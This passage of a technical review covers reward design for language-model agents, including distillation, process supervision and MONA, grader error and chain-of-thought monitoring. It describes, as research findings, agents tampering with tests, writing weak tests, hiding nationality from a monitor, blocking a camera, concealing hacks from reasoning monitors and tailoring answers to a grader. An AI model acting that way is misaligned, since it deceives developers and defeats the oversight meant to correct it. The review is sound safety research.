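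When Xu and colleagues shuffled the results between answers, average accuracy on three of the benchmarks fell by 1.7 points. The gain therefore came partly from the information about which answers were right and partly from the change in how the method treats large and small scores.

*Reward-Aligned Distillation* (Chen, Su et al., 2026) estimates more directly how each score affects results. Its method, RAD, temporarily updates the student and has it answer a new set of problems. RAD uses the results to estimate which changes to the model would raise the reward, then discards the temporary update. It gives each of the teacher's scores a weight between −1 and 1, depending on whether following that score would move the model toward those changes or away from them. A negative weight trains the student away from the teacher's preference.

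These reversals contributed much of the benefit. On four mathematics competitions, a 1.7-billion-parameter student reached 32.7% with the full method and 25.0% when the weights could not go below zero.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation*, apply a simpler rule to a teacher that has read the solution. The student learns from all of each right answer with forward KL, but from only about the first 100 tokens of each wrong answer, with reverse KL. They cut wrong answers short because, as in the CriticOPD experiments, the teacher became less able to correct a wrong answer the further the answer had gone. In the ErrOPD experiments, students copied teachers' mistakes fastest with forward KL, so using it only on right answers should keep out any mistake that the answer check detects.

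The table compares the three methods with their ingredients. Each study used different benchmarks, so only the figures within a row are comparable.

| Method | Student | Results alone (GRPO) | Teacher's scores alone | Both | Extra answers in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R²-OPD | Qwen3-1.7B | – | 42.7% | 46.2% | None |
| R²-OPD | Qwen3-4B | – | 48.4% | 50.8% | None |
| RAD | Qwen3-1.7B | 24.5% | 31.1% | 39.1% | As many again per update |
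| RAD | Qwen3-4B | 57.3% | 53.1% | 59.8% | As many again per update |
| Outcome-guided self-distillation | Qwen3-1.7B | 37.7% | 42.3% | 44.4% | None |
| Outcome-guided self-distillation | Qwen3-4B | 62.7% | 62.6% | 64.9% | None |

The most informative test of RAD used the larger student. The teacher scored 65.2% and the student started at 52.4%, yet ordinary distillation raised the student's score by less than a point. Training on results alone raised it by almost five. The same teacher became useful when RAD used results to decide which of its scores to follow. Chen and colleagues gave RAD half as many updates as the other methods so that all the methods generated the same number of answers. RAD still took 26.8 hours with this student, compared with 12.5 for ordinary distillation and 14.8 for GRPO.

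In R²-OPD's experiments, the 4-billion-parameter student scored higher than its teacher, which reached 46.4%. Students trained with ordinary distillation also beat the teacher, so the experiments don't show that outcomes are needed to surpass it.

### When results are slow, rare or easy to fake

When results are slow or expensive to obtain, methods that reuse the student's existing answers have a clear advantage because they need only one check per answer. ProVer and RAD need new attempts, and each attempt needs its own result. That is practical for a mathematics problem that a program can mark in a second, but much less so for a task that takes a day.

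When success is rare, outcomes provide little information about which steps to reward. If all eight attempts at a task fail, ProVer learns no more from them than GRPO does. In its main setting, RAD starts every weight at zero, so it doesn't use the teacher either if no task in a batch has both successes and failures. R²-OPD still learns, but it treats every answer as wrong and so gives less weight to the teacher's positive feedback. At this stage, it is better to train the agent on the reference alone or with shaped rewards, which helped Sun and colleagues' agents in tasks with no reward before the first success. Training can switch to outcomes once the agent succeeds often enough to compare its attempts.

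The hardest case is a result that the agent can fake. Suppose a coding agent can pass the tests by tampering with them, and the reference values the start at 0.5 but the tampering path at only 0.1. The agent loses 0.4 when it begins to tamper, then gains 0.9 when the tests pass. Its total is 0.5, the same as for an honest solution. Shaping preserves whichever policy is best under the reward as written, even if that policy exploits a loophole. ProVer could make matters worse, because success rates would jump after the tampering and the program would confirm it as the pivotal step.

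To discourage tampering, a developer can permanently add the reference's rating to the result, with some weight w, instead of letting it cancel out. Suppose honest work passes the tests half the time and the reference rates it 0.8, while tampering always passes and the reference rates it 0.1. Honest work then scores 0.5 + 0.8w on average and tampering scores 1 + 0.1w, so w has to be above 0.71. But in the two-branch example, the same rule gives 1 + 0.2w to branch A and 0.6 + 0.9w to branch B, so any w above 0.57 makes the agent choose B, the worse branch. A weight large enough to prevent the tampering would therefore also make the agent repeat the reference's mistake.

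## When reference-based grading improves oversight

Adding a reference's rating to the result can stop an agent from tampering with its tests, but it also makes the agent repeat the reference's mistakes. A stricter safety measure is process supervision, which leaves the result out and rewards a step only if an overseer approves of it. The overseer can be a person, a model or a team of both.

Training on approval reinforces only steps that looked sensible before anyone knew how they would turn out, while training on outcomes reinforces whatever led to a good result, including steps that nobody would have approved or that nobody understands. Training on approval also works when results arrive too late to be useful. For example, a developer can judge today whether a thirty-year forecast used the right evidence.

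A developer could instead put the same effort into a better outcome measure, like the database checks in ThinkingBox. That works if someone can list in advance everything the agent must not do.

### Approving steps without rewarding results

Step scores are not enough by themselves, because in ordinary reinforcement learning a step also gets credit for the rewards that follow it. An agent can therefore learn steps that each look fine but add up to something the overseer would reject. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call this multi-step reward hacking in *MONA*. It involves at least two steps, each necessary for the high reward but not enough alone.

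Their method, MONA (short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), removes the credit for later rewards:

```
ordinary training:   maximize  reward(s, a) + expected later rewards
MONA:                maximize  reward(s, a) + approval(s, a)
```

The overseer sets the approval for an action by predicting how much it will help with the rest of the task, without seeing what it led to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer can see why each step is useful. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way gains nothing by influencing later situations or rewards. It can still gain by influencing the approval, for instance by making a step look better than it is.

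They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, using the same rewards for both methods.

In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A fixed model graded the tests for correctness but not for coverage. One problem was to decide whether a triangle has two equal sides. An agent could submit ten triangles that all have two equal sides, and a program that always answers "true" would pass every test.

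The reward for the tests counted a tenth as much as the reward for the code. Suppose the agent's honest code would pass 70% of a thorough set of tests. Writing thorough tests then earns 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8, and writing one-sided tests earns 0.1 + 1 = 1.1, so ordinary training reinforces the one-sided tests. Under MONA, the test-writing step earns 0.1 either way, so the agent has no reason to weaken its tests.

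Ordinary training produced agents that wrote easy tests. They earned high rewards but did badly on a separate set of good tests. MONA's agents earned lower rewards but did better on the separate set.

In the second environment, the same model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then made a decision using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time.

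Agents from ordinary training scored higher than is possible without knowing the applicant's nationality, yet the monitor detected almost nothing to penalize because the agents had hidden it in the tone of the summary. One agent described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with concern. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinarily trained agents did much worse. The change did not affect MONA's agents, which scored about as well as an agent can without using nationality.

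The third environment was a grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 per step. A camera monitored the hole and ended the episode when it detected a box going in. An agent that blocked the camera's view could push in both boxes and earn 2, which increased its total reward if it took fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, but MONA's agent did not.

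These results show that MONA can prevent hacks that step scores alone don't prevent, but they come only from settings built to contain a hack. The language-model tasks had just two steps, and the researchers had to prompt the coding model to be a bad programmer so that training could improve it. In a fourth environment, where two agents bid in a series of auctions, ordinary training never settled into the collusion the researchers expected, so there was no hack for MONA to prevent.

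The loan task is also weak evidence for the value of approval. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so it favoured mentions of nationality, and the results were much the same. The benefit in this task seems to have come from removing credit for later rewards.

### Why approval has to ignore results

Using rollouts to improve on the overseer's predictions can bring the hack back. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model make the decision from each summary and used the resulting reward as the approval. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the frozen model.

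Math-Shepherd's labels, Setlur and colleagues' progress scores and ProVer's credits all come from rollouts. Training on them can therefore bring back the incentive to fake a good result wherever an agent is able to. Chess doesn't have this problem because nobody can fake a checkmate.

Farquhar and colleagues rank the ways to produce approval from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer decides on approval | Remaining problem |
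|---|---|
| Predicts whether the step would help if the overseer finished the task | The agent is limited to plans the overseer could carry out |
| Predicts how useful the step will be if the agent continues | The agent can make a step look better than it is |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a successful hack and approve of it |
| Finishes the task in a simulator or in reality | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
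| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator | The agent can learn any hack that works in the simulator |
| Waits for the real result | The agent has the same incentives as in ordinary training |

They expect the overseer should usually predict how useful the step will be to the agent, since judging a plan is easier than making one and carrying it out. The approval in their main experiments was based on this kind of prediction.

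### What the agent gives up

An agent that learns only from an overseer's predictions is unlikely to learn strategies that the overseer can't appreciate. In 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol with the help of a move that top players first thought was a blunder but that later proved brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would probably not have found that move.

In Go, this is purely a loss, because the result measures exactly what the developer wants. But if the outcome measure has flaws, a strategy that nobody understands may be brilliant or may exploit them, and the overseer may be unable to tell which.

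The agent can still become better than its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the exact value of letting an expert finish the task, the agent does at least as well as that expert from any situation. A chess player may overlook a strong move during a game but recognize it when someone else suggests it, so an agent that finds such moves and learns from the player's judgments can outplay the player.

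Grading each action by an expert's value estimates is the same one-step method as AggreVaTe. Sun and colleagues extended it to longer lookaheads so that real rewards could correct for a poor reference. Farquhar and colleagues keep the lookahead short because the rewards may be less reliable than the reference. The best length depends on whether the developer has more reason to trust the rewards or the reference.

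The grid task shows both effects. With noise added to the approval, the agent needed a longer lookahead to perform well, but a longer lookahead also made it more likely to block the camera. Even with a lot of noise, the agent performed well without the hack at some intermediate length. The researchers could find that length because they knew what the hack was, but a developer usually doesn't know this.

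In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended trying better monitoring first. They meant MONA for much more capable agents, and for cases where a developer can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all.

### When the grader misses mistakes

MONA does not prevent hacks that take a single step. In the coding task, an agent could write a program that recognizes each test and prints the expected answer. Developers therefore need a skilled overseer and steps small enough for that overseer to judge reliably.

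Models can be poor graders of work they could not do well themselves. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. They scored 70 to 74 points on the multiple-choice test, while the examiners expected more than 90%. When a model graded the exam, its marks differed substantially from the examiners' marks. This is one exam with models from 2025, so it is limited evidence about current graders.

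Giving the grader a reliable answer can help a great deal, as Stockfish's output did for GPT-5.4 in chess. But the grading then depends on how reliable the source of the answer is, and the hardest tasks may have no such source. Some steps, such as a robot walking into the same wall three times, are easier to judge because the evidence is in the record.

A developer can measure a grader's reliability on steps whose quality is already known. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes two such measurements in its estimates, the share of good work that a judge approves and the share of bad work that it approves by mistake. If q is the true share of good steps, then

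```
approval rate = q × (approval rate for good steps) + (1 − q) × (approval rate for bad steps)
```

Suppose a grader approves 95% of good steps and 20% of bad ones. If 70% of an agent's steps are good, the grader approves 72.5% of all steps, and the developer can use the formula to recover the true figure of 70%.

Training can make these measurements out of date. Suppose the agent learns to make bad steps that look good, so the grader's approval rate for bad steps rises from 20% to 80%, while the true share of good steps falls to 60%. The overall approval rate rises to 89%. A developer who still uses the 20% figure will calculate that 92% of the steps are good. The developer therefore has to measure the grader's error rates again on steps the agent takes after training.

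A grader can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) argue that such a grader may fail on new problems, and that most studies of oversight check only the verdicts. They collected solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban. Experts confirmed which solutions were correct and identified the errors in the others, so a developer can check whether a grader's criticism matches the errors the experts found.

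A grader is less likely to catch mistakes that it shares with the agent. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 10% of its steps and the grader misses 20% of mistakes in general. If their errors are independent, the grader misses a mistake in 2% of all steps. If the two models learned from similar data and the grader misses 80% of this agent's mistakes, that rises to 8%.

A second grader would reduce the 2% to 0.4% if its errors were also independent, but it would barely change the 8% if it had the same blind spots as the first. The leading Go programs shared a weakness against ring attacks, so one would have been a poor check on another's grading.

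Checking only the steps graders disagree on would miss these errors, so experts also need to examine a random sample of the steps that every grader approved.

### Agents that learn to please the grader

An agent can behave well during training without adopting the goal its developer intended. It may instead have learned to work out what the grader will reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a model from late in training that was asked for a random odd number. Apparently stray data in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

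To measure this tendency, they took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, graders rewarded a certain way of writing loops and the developer preferred another. The other copy's documents gave the opposite preferences. Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers calculated

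```
grader gap = use of the style when the grader wants it − use of the style when the developer wants it
```

If the copies used the style 90% and 20% of the time, the gap would be 70 percentage points. A model that followed the developer instead would have a negative gap.

The gap grew from early to late versions of o3. Similar gaps between two parties other than the grader, such as the user and the developer, stayed near zero. Training therefore made the model more sensitive to the grader's wishes in particular.

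The researchers also tested honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool but could finish the work only by using it. The late version's behaviour depended much more than the early version's on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or task completion.

To check the measure, they applied it to a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to hack its rewards. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The effect was much smaller for a second model, Kimi K2.5, which had learned reward hacking less thoroughly.

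The o3 results come from one training run and don't compare outcome rewards with step approval. Step approval could make the problem worse, since it gives the agent a grade to predict at every step. If the reference is an exact solver, scoring well and making good decisions are the same thing. If the reference is a person or model, the two differ wherever the grader is wrong, and the agent may behave differently when it predicts that it won't be graded.

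Approval-seeking also weakens safety tests, since a model may be honest in a test because it expects the test to reward honesty. Højmark and colleagues therefore recommend looking for the tendency during training instead of relying on tests of the finished model.

### Scoring actions and scoring reasoning

Language models often write out their reasoning before they act, and a grader can read that too. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4o look for reward hacking in the reasoning of o3-mini, a stronger model, as it worked on coding tasks. They found that monitoring the reasoning could be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs.

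Penalizing reasoning that reveals a shortcut can discourage the shortcut, but a model can also avoid the penalty by taking the shortcut without mentioning it. In OpenAI's experiments, adding a monitor to the training reward helped while the pressure on the model was low.

Google found evidence of this in a small training run that was not part of any production model. Google ran it to estimate the effect of training directly on a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

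Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, but hacking-associated features in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start, so Google attributes the drop in mentions to the pressure on the reasoning.

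The model may have taken more shortcuts overall. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, every 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end. The number the model mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80, while the number it did not mention would have risen from 11 to 46. A developer who counted only the hacks the model mentioned would have concluded that hacking was becoming rarer.

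The agents in the loan task likewise kept using nationality but avoided mentioning it. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves resistant bacteria alive.

Scoring the steps of a mathematical solution carries less of this risk, because the steps are part of the work the developer wants. An agent's private reasoning is mainly useful as evidence of why it acts as it does, and it is better evidence if the developer reads it but rewards only the actions. On-policy distillation scores the reasoning as well as the actions, because the teacher scores every word.

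### References for the strongest models

A developer can grade a small model with a larger one, but the strongest model has no larger one to grade it, so its reference needs an advantage other than size.

One way to get a stronger reference is to use more computing time. AlphaGo Zero's search remained much stronger than its network alone, so it could still be used to train the network after the program had passed every human player. A language model can similarly grade its own quick answers after reasoning at length. But extra time doesn't remove every error, and KataGo still lost games when it ran 10 million simulations per move. A developer can check such a reference by training an adversary to find actions that the reference rates as good but that lead to bad results. Checking whether the ratings stay the same as the search gets longer is a weaker test, because KataGo was consistently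 wrong about rings of stones.

Another option is debate, in which two models argue for different answers in front of a weaker judge. Recchia and colleagues cite studies in which judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single model assigned to argue for a right or wrong answer, and in which accuracy rose with the debaters' skill.

Debate can also favour answers that are easy to defend. Recchia and colleagues give the example of a model asked for the most likely next word in a document. It may recognize the right word from patterns it can't explain and then argue for another word that is easier to justify. So besides counting correct verdicts, a developer should compare the debaters' criticisms with errors that experts have marked, to see whether the winners found real flaws.

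People can also judge better with help from models. In a study that Recchia and colleagues cite, reviewers found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read criticisms written by a model.

In Paul Christiano's proposal of iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard question into parts, gives the parts to copies of the current model and combines their answers. Developers train the next model to match the combined answer, and the person then works with copies of that model. This resembles expert iteration, with the person and the copies in place of tree search. But AlphaZero also learned from the results of real games. Amplification has no such correction, so a mistake in one round can carry over into the next.

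Researchers can check this kind of oversight on tasks where a model outperforms ordinary people but not experts, a design they call sandwiching. Non-experts supervise the model with the tools the method provides, and experts then grade the result. In one such study, according to Recchia and colleagues, people who could question a model did better than the model alone or people without it. For tasks beyond every expert, evidence about whether the oversight works has to come from easier tasks.

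Some tasks need no stronger judge because a program can check the outcome, for example by verifying a proof or running tests. These checks can grade an agent of any ability, but only on what they cover. The independent check is a second set of tests that the agent never sees and that is not used in training. A set like this exposed the weak code in the MONA experiment.

A different approach uses a supervisor that is weaker than the agent. In 2023, OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2. GPT-4 did better than its supervisor, though not as well as when it trained on correct labels. This approach could work if a strong model already understands the task and needs only to learn what people want from it. But the model may also learn the supervisor's mistakes, as some student models did in the ErrOPD experiments.

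Weak models may be more useful as checkers than as sources of answers. GPT-4o's monitoring of o3-mini is one example. Another is the prover-verifier game, in which a strong model is trained to write solutions that a weaker model can check. In a study of grade-school mathematics that Recchia and colleagues describe, this training made the strong model's explanations easier to follow but modestly reduced its accuracy.

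The same game can also test the checker, because the researchers trained a "sneaky" prover to write wrong solutions that look convincing. The share of these solutions that the weak model accepts measures how easily an agent could mislead it. This share is a minimum, since the agent under supervision may be better at deception than the sneaky prover.
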